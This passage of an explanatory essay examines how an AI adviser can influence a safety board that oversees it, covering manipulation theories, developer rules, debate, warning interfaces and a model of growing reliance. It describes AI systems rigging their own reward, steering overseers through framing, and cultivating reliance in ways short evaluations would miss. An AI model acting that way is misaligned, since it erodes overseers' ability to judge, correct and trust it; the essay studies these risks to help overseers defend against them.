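| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
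| Each either answer, independently, with equal chances | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The same answer as each other, with equal chances of either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

In the top row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, the child can't improve the odds, but the parents disagree half the time, and then the career still depends on which parent the child asks. The bottom row is the only one where the child learns something that was already settled.

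Being unriggable is not enough, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. With or without the swap, the AI has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Kamenica and Gentzkow's funding board had a similar problem, because the adviser got what it wanted even though the board's beliefs were right on average.

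An uninfluenceable learning process would prevent this kind of steering, and Armstrong and colleagues present a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Such a process suits a board that set a limit years ago and has forgotten it, because the adviser can find the limit in the minutes. An unsettled board has no limit for the adviser to discover, but it could declare that its limit is whatever its members would say after reading a fixed briefing by somebody else. The adviser could then predict that answer but not change it. The person who writes the briefing would control the framing instead of the adviser.

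### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, since inaction always passes its test. They regard influence on preferences as natural and propose to limit it. Their AI would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values.
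- The person must broadly endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
- The AI's influence on the person's preferences must stay within a budget.
- The AI must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The budget would limit the head of safety's drift by capping how far her expected view may move from the view she would have held under a baseline policy. In education the baseline might be a human tutor, and in her case it might be a human adviser. If her trust would have stayed at 30 under the baseline, a maximum gap of 10 points would stop the drift after 50 consultations, well before her trust reached 70. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures distance from the baseline, which is more useful against slow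 drift. They also limit the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

However, somebody has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget. A generous budget permits the drift, while a tight one could stop the adviser from passing on good evidence that AI systems have become more trustworthy, unless the baseline adviser would have passed it on too. The second constraint, if used alone, has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the person's values at the end, and Bob would endorse his conversion once converted. The fourth constraint rules out misleading the board about the failure rate, but a board with accurate beliefs could still choose a limit of either ten or fifty. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in preferences are improvements.

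Each of these proposals needs such a decision to avoid both unwanted influence and paralysis. Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist. People manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, without a general theory. Societies also hold elections, although mathematicians have proved that no method of combining votes has every property one would want. The comparison with friends is less encouraging if the adviser, unlike most friends, could predict how the board would respond to every possible wording.

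## Can manipulation be recognised by the adviser's methods or aims?

If an adviser could predict how the safety board would respond to every possible wording, the board would probably want to forbid it from manipulating them. *Manipulation* is influence on beliefs or desires that is objectionable because of its methods or aims. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration are familiar examples, but philosophers disagree about what makes them manipulative. The board's adviser has to choose one of three accurate opening lines for its briefing, and it uses none of these tactics.

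### Methods that count as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most theories of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

One theory says that manipulation works by bypassing reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy Coke without thinking about it, although real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. Taken strictly, the theory fails to cover guilt trips and nagging, because their targets do think before giving in. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on someone's thinking as manipulation, but that would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing smartly for an interview.

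A related theory, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits framing well, since readers rarely notice that another description was available, but it leaves out peer pressure, which is usually obvious. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager can manipulate someone by nagging for a new phone without hiding any intention.

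Trickery theories treat manipulation as similar to deception, but not limited to causing false beliefs. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention also falls short when someone concentrates on a less relevant matter. These theories explain Iago's treatment of Othello better than they explain nagging, which needn't mislead anyone.

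Pressure theories explain nagging more easily. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks instead at what manipulators lack. On his *indifference view*, influence is manipulative if it serves some goal but the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. He borrows the example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes, and who would switch to slogans if those worked better.

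These theories differ on whether the board's three opening lines are manipulative: "99.7% of trials were clean", "a tenfold improvement" and "30 incidents a day at 10,000 tasks a day".

| Manipulation as | Permits | Forbids | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | All three lines, since members think about what they read | Nothing in the briefing | Which line to use |
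| Any non-rational influence | None of the lines | All three, since each works partly through framing | How to begin at all |
| Hidden influence | Any line, if the adviser explains its likely effect | Any line whose effect members couldn't easily notice | Which line to use and explain |
| Trickery | A line that directs attention to what matters most | Using the tenfold improvement to distract from the failure rate | Which figure matters most |
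| Pressure | All three lines | Making refusal costly, for example by asking again every week | Which line to use |
| Indifference to reasons | Any line chosen to show members their reasons | Any line chosen only because it works | What reasons the members have |

Trickery theories come closest to ranking the lines, because board members need the failure rate before they reduce human checks, and "a tenfold improvement" doesn't give it. It is harder to say whether the 99.7% or the 30 deserves more attention, because that depends on whether the board should care more about the reliability of each task or the daily total, which its members haven't settled.

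An adviser can also apply pressure by making true statements. If it tells members that the research staff will blame them for any delay, and this is true, it deceives nobody but still makes it harder for them to refuse.

On Klenk's view, the same statement can be acceptable from one adviser and manipulative from another. Suppose developers trained an adviser on board members' ratings, and it learned to open with a reassuring comparison between two models because such comparisons scored well. Klenk would count this as manipulative even though nobody intended it, because he considers a system's function as well as people's intentions. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which suggests whatever serves its goal, whether or not the viewer has reason to watch it. An adviser that opened with the same comparison because members had asked how the two models differ would be doing nothing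 wrong.

Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if their aim had been to reveal reasons. The board could try this on its adviser by asking for a second briefing whose only purpose is to make the considerations clear. If the first briefing opens with "a tenfold improvement" and the second opens with the failure rate, the difference suggests that the first was written with some other aim. But an adviser trained on ratings might also have learned a slanted idea of clarity, and then the two briefings would match even though both were slanted.

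Klenk acknowledges that he hasn't fully specified what revealing reasons involves, and that his test could classify too many AI systems as manipulative. The first problem is worse when a board's views are unsettled. The adviser can show members how many incidents to expect, but whether 30 a day is a reason to refuse depends on how much they mind incidents, which they are still working out.

### Influence through the situation

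Someone can also get the result they want without changing what people believe, a kind of strategy the political scientist William Riker called "structuring the world so you can win". In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him, and although the psychiatrist doesn't, the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request.

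An adviser that wanted approval could do something similar by leaving out the option of 1,000 tasks a day, or by drafting a resolution that takes effect unless a member objects. The board members' beliefs might all still be accurate. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve "manipulation" for tampering with people's psychology, so a rule based on her usage could miss both moves. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have yet to draw a convincing line between such tampering and moves like these, so an overseer should probably want a rule that covers both.

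Deliberate steering isn't justified just because some framing is inevitable, as Sunstein and Thaler's critics argued. The encyclopedia gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but has no excuse for pushing a rival for a job out of the door.

### Rules that developers and lawmakers have written

Developers have to instruct their models without waiting for philosophers to agree. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, treats a false impression created through selective framing as deception, even if every statement is true. It also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses reason. Under its rule of thumb, something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

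These provisions borrow from several of the philosophical theories. They would stop the adviser from opening with "a tenfold improvement" to make failures seem rarer than they are, but they don't determine which opening line it should use when none would create a false impression. The rule of thumb is good at catching an adviser with something to hide, but an adviser that opened with "99.7% of trials were clean" because test reports usually start with the success rate could comfortably disclose that reason. Disclosure would reveal more if it included the expected effect, for instance that seven boards in ten would approve after reading one line and four in ten after another.

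Several Claude models contributed to the constitution, according to its acknowledgements. AI systems have therefore already had some part in writing the rules on how they may influence people.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for OpenAI's models. Its central rule on this subject is that a model shouldn't steer users in pursuit of an agenda. OpenAI says the purpose is to help users "make their own best decisions". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers an earlier edition, the rule also prohibits steering by selective emphasis. Developers may set a model's tone and role but may not present an AI as neutral while it secretly promotes a cause.

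The board's adviser has no agenda, so the rule seems to permit any of the three lines. If the rule banned selective emphasis regardless of motive, it would forbid every one-page briefing. The word "agenda" is also less clear when the overseers work for the company that wrote the rule. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. An adviser to OpenAI's safety reviewers could treat framing that serves this goal as part of its job. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

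Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability of models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A decision about a powerful model is high-stakes, but nobody is misusing the board's adviser. The three lines also use none of the manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues tested.

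The EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules with the force of law. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when several further conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
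- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect is enough to meet the first condition, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. But the technique must still be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and an accurate briefing is unlikely to qualify. Board members who can ask for the missing figures also keep most of their ability to make an informed decision. The third condition is hard to apply to an unsettled board, because it may be unclear what the members would otherwise have decided.

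All four rules would catch an adviser that flatters or swindles, but they give little guidance to one that does neither and still has to choose what to say first.

A stricter rule could list what an adviser is allowed to do and forbid everything else. Computer security uses a similar approach when a system accepts only items on a safe list, which is usually more secure than blocking only known threats. The rule might allow an adviser only to report results, show calculations and answer questions. That would exclude many tactics that nobody had thought to forbid, although somebody would still have to decide which result to present first.

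### Asking the adviser what it is trying to do

In Christiano's test of the adviser's aims, the overseer asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, then probes the answer for inconsistency. An adviser that secretly wanted approval would have to invent another purpose, such as helping the board understand the risks, and make everything else it said fit that purpose. The board could ask why the briefing left out the option of 1,000 tasks a day, or how the briefing would have opened if the failure rate had been 1%. It could put the same questions to a second copy of the adviser that hadn't seen the first copy's answers. Each answer is another chance to catch a lie, though a sufficiently capable liar might pass the test.

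A sincere adviser can also be wrong about its own purpose. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan may well be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to and would presumably deny it in good faith. Similarly, an adviser that had learned to reassure people because reassurance earned high ratings might report that it was only trying to be clear.

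Dai's counterexample is harder to deal with, because his adviser describes its aims correctly. It is honest and wants to help, but has a skewed sense of which arguments matter. This could change what it puts in a briefing. In an invented case, the page gives the expected 30 incidents a day and has room for three considerations. The adviser picks the three it rates highest, but it overrates any consideration it can express as a number by three points.

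| Consideration | Favours | Sound rating out of 10 | Adviser's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may hide some failures from the people checking it | Refusal | 9 | 9 |
| The trials may not resemble real work | Refusal | 8 | 8 |
| The failure rate fell from 3% to 0.3% | Approval | 7 | 10 |
| Less checking would save 40 hours of staff time a day | Approval | 6 | 9 |

With sound ratings, the page would include the first three considerations, two of which favour refusal. The skewed adviser replaces the doubt about the trials with the saving in staff time, so two of its three considerations favour approval. If asked what it was trying to do, it replies that it wanted to give the board the most important considerations. This is true, and further questions about its aims will reveal no inconsistency. Other copies of the adviser will agree with it, because they share the skew.

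Trickery theorists disagree about what would make this adviser manipulative. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, so the adviser would not count. Jason Hanna judges reasons by an objective standard, and the adviser would count because the page draws too much attention to staff time. Klenk would probably agree with Mills that the adviser isn't manipulative, since it chose the page's contents to reveal reasons, even though it did so badly.

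Bad advice may therefore be a better description than manipulation. That doesn't make the board any safer, but it suggests that members, as well as asking about the adviser's purpose, could ask which consideration it ranked fourth and why it ranked the others higher. They might then notice that it keeps favouring considerations that come with numbers. This works if members can recognise a good ranking. But if the question is what a superintelligent AI should value, their own sense of which arguments matter may be as unreliable as the adviser's.

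Theories that require intent face a further difficulty with AI, which may lack intentions. The encyclopedia lists several responses. One could drop the requirement, conclude that machines never manipulate, allow that they do so in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care to prevent it. The last option suits overseers who train their own advisers, because it makes someone responsible for checking the adviser's sense of what matters before anyone relies on it.

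### An adviser with no stake in the conclusion

If probing an adviser's aims is unreliable, one could try to build an adviser with no aim for what people conclude. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with human-like motivation safe, considers this proposal in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). The AI would supply relevant information but be indifferent to what people end up wanting. The information may well change their wishes, but the AI wouldn't have selected it to change them in a particular direction.

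This proposal has much in its favour. The adviser in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example designed a study that passed bad research directions, and an adviser indifferent to funding would have had no reason to do so. Byrnes agrees that the proposal matches most people's sense of fair advice.

He objects that an indifferent adviser would be bad at explaining things. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover important truths, especially about alignment, and explain them to people. For this he wants something like a "disagreeable nerd" that notices when people are confused and works out how to clear up the confusion. Nobody can explain a strange new idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. But trying to make people understand means trying to change their beliefs, and what people want depends partly on what they believe.

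Suppose a board member reads "0.3%" as three incidents a day. An adviser will let the mistake stand unless it cares what she believes. If it does care, it will explain that 0.3% of 10,000 is 30, and may try a diagram if that fails. It has then worked hard to change her belief, and probably her vote.

One commenter under the post suggested that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not try to influence what they finally decide. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it, perhaps out of bias, the AI would not press them further. This works well for the member who misread the percentage, because the adviser can stop once she can calculate it correctly.

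It is less clear when the adviser should stop explaining if the argument is about how much evidence is enough. For example, the adviser might explain that three failures are too few for a precise estimate, and a board member might reply that the estimate is good enough for him. He may have understood and disagreed, or he may not have understood. An adviser that treats disagreement as confusion will keep explaining until he agrees. It could instead ask him to restate the argument and stop if he does so fairly, whatever he concludes. The board could then check whether he had understood.

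Another commenter would allow an AI to influence beliefs only in certain ways. An AI helping a company write the rules for its models could explain the relevant considerations, but without regard to what people would later do with their new beliefs. If it thought the rules might lead to a bad result, it should say so in a note that a person could understand, rather than slant its explanations to get better rules. The commenter concedes Byrnes's point that such limits may make the AI less useful. The note seems valuable because it gives board members an open argument they can reject, instead of influencing them covertly.

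A third commenter asked how to tell the disagreeable nerd from someone who wants everyone to understand a conspiracy theory. Both are sincere and care about the listener. This is Dai's problem again, and an adviser with skewed judgement makes it worse by trying harder to be understood. The commenter added that pressing a point is more acceptable when the listener wants to hear it or when the stakes are high. The stakes are nearly always high for a board that oversees advanced AI, so the second condition would restrain an adviser very little.

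### Does the ordinary concept rest on a mistake?

Byrnes makes a more radical claim in the same post, published on 11 May 2026. He thinks nobody will find an exact definition of manipulation that is useful for AI alignment, because the ordinary concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will.

Byrnes's argument starts with how people think about living things. When something keeps surprising us, we tend to regard unpredictability as part of its nature. If its movements are hard to predict but their result isn't, we say that it wants the result. For example, we can't predict exactly how someone will reach for a cup of coffee, but we can predict that they will drink it. Byrnes thinks people apply the same model to themselves. They imagine an inner self whose wants cause its actions but have no cause themselves.

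Wants have causes. An empty stomach, for example, releases a hormone that makes people want food. The intuitive picture of manipulation instead treats free will as uncaused, and counts a person as manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people feel that Bob's will caused the press and that Ahmed was merely his instrument. But if every want has earlier causes, there is no uncaused starting point that could show whose will was responsible.

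Byrnes expects this to matter more as AI improves, because a system that can better predict how people's wishes respond to their surroundings will have less use for the idea of an uncaused will, and so for a concept of manipulation built on it. He also notes that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. For example, the titles of books on charming people describe it as winning friends. An AI with an aim of its own might likewise change people's norms gradually while classifying all of its influence as helpful advice.

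He looks for a more exact definition elsewhere and doesn't find one. For example, one could define an agent as something that reaches predictable ends by unpredictable means. But someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could pursue them ingeniously and still count as an agent. Penalising an AI for having large effects on people's goals doesn't help either, since good advice also has large effects on them.

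His account of how people think is plausible, but he offers it as his own reading of human psychology and says it partly reflects mainstream Western culture. He also declines to apply his conclusion to language models, the advisers that overseers have now.

Several commenters doubted that manipulation depends on free will. One defined deceptive manipulation without it, as an AI communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person incorrect beliefs, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will mainly to show that manipulation might have no exact definition, and that his search for a definition didn't depend on free will. The commenter's definition easily covers the case of Bob and the button, but it doesn't cover the board's adviser, which tells no falsehoods and has no preference about the vote.

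Another commenter proposed asking who benefits. On this test, persuasion is manipulation if it harms the person persuaded and is done for the persuader's own gain, but it is counsel if it is done for that person's good, even if the persuader also gains. Most philosophers would disagree, because they think manipulating people for their own good can still be wrong. The test also requires a view of what is good for the board, which is hard to reach when the dispute is about how much risk to accept.

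According to the most ambitious reply, an exact concept of manipulation probably does exist. A general intelligence presumably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The part working on one of these could often do better by taking resources that another part needs. If the parts did this constantly, the whole system would fail, so any working intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that people don't consist of such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party still remembers the party, and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. His critic replied that people often get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. The argument gives some reason to keep looking for a definition but, as the critic admitted, doesn't supply one.

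### A line that people draw themselves

One commenter accepted that there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, but thought people could draw a good enough one. An overseer would tell the AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases for the overseer to decide. The result wouldn't be perfect, but the overseer might be well satisfied with it.

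Some scholars take a similar view for practical purposes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for it. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying which feature of an influence made someone complain and asking whether it is a problem. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a matter of degree with no clear boundary. People manage with many such concepts, so the lack of an exact definition does less damage than Byrnes fears, at least when people can still question and correct the adviser.

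Byrnes considered relying on human judgement but worried that an AI could gradually change it. He also thinks people should judge an influence in advance, because someone an AI has brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. Advance consent is imperfect too. One commenter noted that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

The commenters tested the idea on a hypothetical AI that follows instructions but also has a mild preference for a future full of pink ponies. If told to avoid anything its user would call manipulation, it might look for whatever produces the most ponies without breaking that rule. The sceptic thought this would amount to severe manipulation, even if the hypothetical user never objected to any step. The defender answered that an honest AI would admit to making ponies sound attractive, and the user could tell it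 to stop. The sceptic replied that the AI could steer the user away from asking, or arrange for someone else to ask. The defender thought that an AI that really wanted to avoid manipulating people would use all its intelligence to notice when it was doing so.

Their disagreement depends on how strongly the AI wants ponies. An intent-aligned adviser has no such rival aim, so the defender has the better case here. The adviser could still make honest mistakes, and human judgement may catch some of them. Even without a theory of free will, the board could decide in advance that a briefing must never open with a comparison unless it also gives the failure rate, and that it must always list at least one option between refusal and full approval.

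The board would do better to judge a description of what the adviser did than how the conversation felt, since most of the people whom Sabour and colleagues exposed to manipulative AIs described the AIs as helpful. But the board can't examine every sentence, so the adviser has to decide which questionable choices to report. The adviser that overvalued numbers wouldn't have reported leaving out the doubt about the trials, because it didn't think that choice was questionable.

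## What can overseers do to limit the adviser's influence?

An adviser can't warn the safety board about a bias it doesn't know it has, so the board has to protect itself partly through how it asks for advice and uses it. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but mostly with AIs that, unlike the board's adviser, were instructed to argue for a particular answer or to mislead people.

### Writing a view down first

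The easiest measure is for each overseer to write down a view, with reasons, before reading the adviser's briefing. An overseer might write "no more than 20 incidents a day, because our staff can investigate about that many". If she then votes for 50, her colleagues can ask whether the briefing contained anything new about staffing. Without the note, she may believe that 50 was her view all along.

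Overseers who write down their view before consulting an AI adviser can still be persuaded to abandon it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Participants recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then questioned an AI assigned to argue one side. Those who started with the right answer but little confidence in it switched to the wrong one in 40.7% of cases. Because everyone recorded an answer first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped, but it clearly didn't prevent these switches.

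If the form demands a number, members who haven't settled on one will make one up and may then feel bound to defend it. The form should therefore accept a range or "I don't know". Members should also get the form before any advice, given the earlier finding that people almost stop suspending judgement once AI advice appears. Someone other than the adviser should write the questions, because the wording can change the answers.

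### The same facts in several frames

Evidence from medicine suggests that a board that asks for a neutral briefing won't get one. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients* compared each of the doctors' statements with its bare content and found that the two never matched. For example, one doctor told a patient who was taking a medicine, "Then you can continue with it." The word "then" presents the advice as a conclusion from what the patient had just said.

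Overseers can ask the adviser to present the same facts in several frames. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read one of three messages about the same scan report of torn knee cartilage. The messages described the tear neutrally, as degeneration, or as damage. People who read about damage were more likely to want invasive treatment. Someone who had seen all three messages would at least know that the same tear could be described in other ways.

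People who read two frames may still respond as if they had read only one. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports that people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did people who saw survival rates alone. Only those who saw death rates alone were less inclined to choose it. A board that reads both "99.7% of trials were clean" and "30 incidents a day" might similarly be swayed mainly by one of them.

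Framing doesn't always matter. In *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 first-year medical students in Croatia read either how many people in ten a treatment worked for or how many it didn't work for, and the wording made no difference. Skill with numbers may also help. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* found that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several kinds of framing effect among students and young doctors in Argentina, though some kinds persisted. A board therefore can't tell from the literature how much framing matters for its own decision, but it can test whether different wordings change its members' answers.

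In a hypothetical *framing audit*, staff recruit 100 stand-ins with backgrounds like those of the board members before the vote and randomly divide them into two panels of 50. Both panels get accurate briefings, but the first panel's opens with "a tenfold improvement" and the second's with "30 incidents a day". In the first panel, 35 people (70%) approve the model, compared with 20 (40%) in the second.

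The gap is 30 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.19

so the interval runs from about 11 to 49 points. The frame almost certainly affects the decision, but it might change the verdict of one stand-in in nine or of nearly half. To measure the gap to within 5 points, the staff would need about 700 people in each panel.

The audit measures how much the decision depends on the frame, but it doesn't show which frame is right. Averaging the two panels to get 55% doesn't settle that either, because a different pair of briefings would have given a different average. If the gap is wide, the board learns that its approval would be fragile and that its members should agree on a tolerable number of incidents before they read another briefing.

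A narrow gap between the panels' answers is only modestly reassuring. Both briefings might leave out the option of 1,000 tasks a day, and the panels would then agree because neither had considered it. Replacing the panelists with AI stand-ins would be cheap, but Kauk's finding that 241 models gave similar estimates of AI risk suggests that the stand-ins could share the adviser's leanings.

The audit also creates a risk, because its results show which briefing wins votes. If developers used those results to train the adviser, they would be teaching it to persuade the board, so the board should keep the results out of the training data.

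### Two advisers and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped a lie would be harder to keep up against an opponent that gains by exposing it. Several studies have since compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Two recent studies also asked people for their own answers before the arguments began.

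One study, by Rahman and colleagues, examined COVID-19 claims. The other, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known technologies, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate and served as the single adviser.

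| Study | Arrangement | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate made people more accurate, but a single adviser didn't. The gain was larger in the second study partly because its judges had more room to improve, having started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Rahman and colleagues' results for unconfident judges are the most relevant to unsettled views. Among those who started with the right answer, only 11.8% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 40.7% after talking to a single adviser.

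These comparisons are unfair to a sincere adviser, however. The researchers assigned the single adviser's side without regard to the truth, so it argued for a falsehood about half the time. The detailed results in the COVID-19 study allow a rough correction. When the single adviser argued for the truth, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions, and when it argued for a falsehood they did so in 37%. A single adviser that was right 70% of the time would therefore do about as well as the debates:

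0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%

An adviser that is right more often than that would be better than a debate, at least on claims like these. But the board seldom knows how often its adviser is right about alignment, and a debate offers some protection without that knowledge.

Both studies used questions with correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study led by Carro, used subjective questions, but its judge was an AI and its design gave no way to score the judge's accuracy. If two advisers argued for limits of ten and fifty incidents a day, the members would benefit from hearing a good case for each, but nobody could say whether they had then chosen correctly. Someone would also have had to pick ten and fifty as the positions to defend, and that choice could itself influence the members' decision.

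The format of the debate can also bias the result. Carro and colleagues had both debaters present their arguments at the same time because earlier work suggested that a judge may favour whoever speaks second. The debaters are also usually copies of one model. If that model overrates any consideration it can express as a number, both debaters will overrate it, and neither will have a reason to point this out.

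A busy board might want an AI to judge the debates. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than people. In the newer study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The board would have to test the particular judge it was considering.

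### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that exposes persuasive tactics as the AI uses them. After the AI's third reply, the interface displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it shows a small tag under any suspect reply with the kind of pressure used. A user who clicks on the reply sees the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive it may serve.

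The researchers tested the interface, DISARM, on 488 Americans who were seeking everyday advice from an AI. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking big risks with their money. People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards that conclusion on a scale from 0 to 100, while people with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

That is a big reduction, but the AI had to name its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface's warnings drew on that plan, which an overseer would not have. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. A monitor that could read only the adviser's briefings would have the same difficulty.

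The warned participants also put up little resistance. About 40% of their messages contained none, and they challenged the AI's arguments roughly six times as often as its motives. Their opinion of its ethics and intentions fell further than their willingness to follow its advice. Their confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points during the conversation, just as it did among people who weren't warned.

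It is also unclear what the interface would show a board whose adviser means well. There would be no hidden incentive to reveal, and "a tenfold improvement" is neither flattery nor a scare tactic. A tag such as "this comparison doesn't give the failure rate" might be more useful, but nobody has tested that kind. If decent advice often carried warnings, the members could also learn to ignore them, or to distrust everything the adviser writes.

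### Reliance that grows with use

Warnings apply to one conversation at a time, and none of the head of safety's 200 consultations would have looked alarming on its own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Adam Oberman, 2026) models a related process, in which the longer people use an adviser, the more of its advice they follow.

He tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round a fraction d of that share fades, while the adviser's messages win over a fraction c of the remainder:

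next share = (1 - d) × share + c × (1 - share)

Here d stands for decay and c for cultivation. If the share starts at 0.1, with c = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the next value is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.188. The share keeps rising, passes one half in the seventh round and levels off at c / (c + d), which is about 0.83. With these numbers, reliance fades more slowly than it builds. If the adviser stopped cultivating it, the share would take about 35 rounds to fall by half.

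Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the person's approval, and that people who already rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now but raises it later. Sending it increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

In his worked example, such a message costs 0.1 points of approval. Sent in the first round, it raises the share from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round. Reliance doesn't fade within a session, and the adviser counts each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the message has fourteen later rounds in which to pay for itself, and those are worth

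0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

Over fifteen rounds, the total gain is just less than what the adviser loses by cultivating reliance. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102, which is just more. The adviser's best policy is therefore to cultivate reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones. An evaluator who tested it only in short sessions would miss this behavior.

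A *reset*, which returns the share to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, removes the incentive if it happens before the adviser benefits from its investment. It works less well if a trusting user's share is still high after the reset. Similarly, deleting the adviser's memory of past conversations may do little to change a board member's habit of agreeing with the adviser.

A *cap* stops the share from rising above a fixed level. In the same example, a cap of 0.3 lets the person secure 70% of what they could achieve alone, whatever the adviser does. The general guarantee is weaker, and with rounds discounted by 5%, as here, it rules out nothing unless the cap is below 0.05. The adviser may also still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. But a cap does more than a safety check at launch, which records a share that the adviser then changes.

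A board could imitate a cap by deciding a share of its cases without the adviser. Oberman points out that the people who enforce such a rule often use AI themselves, so they might come to relax it. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap limits good advice along with bad and a reset erases useful memory.

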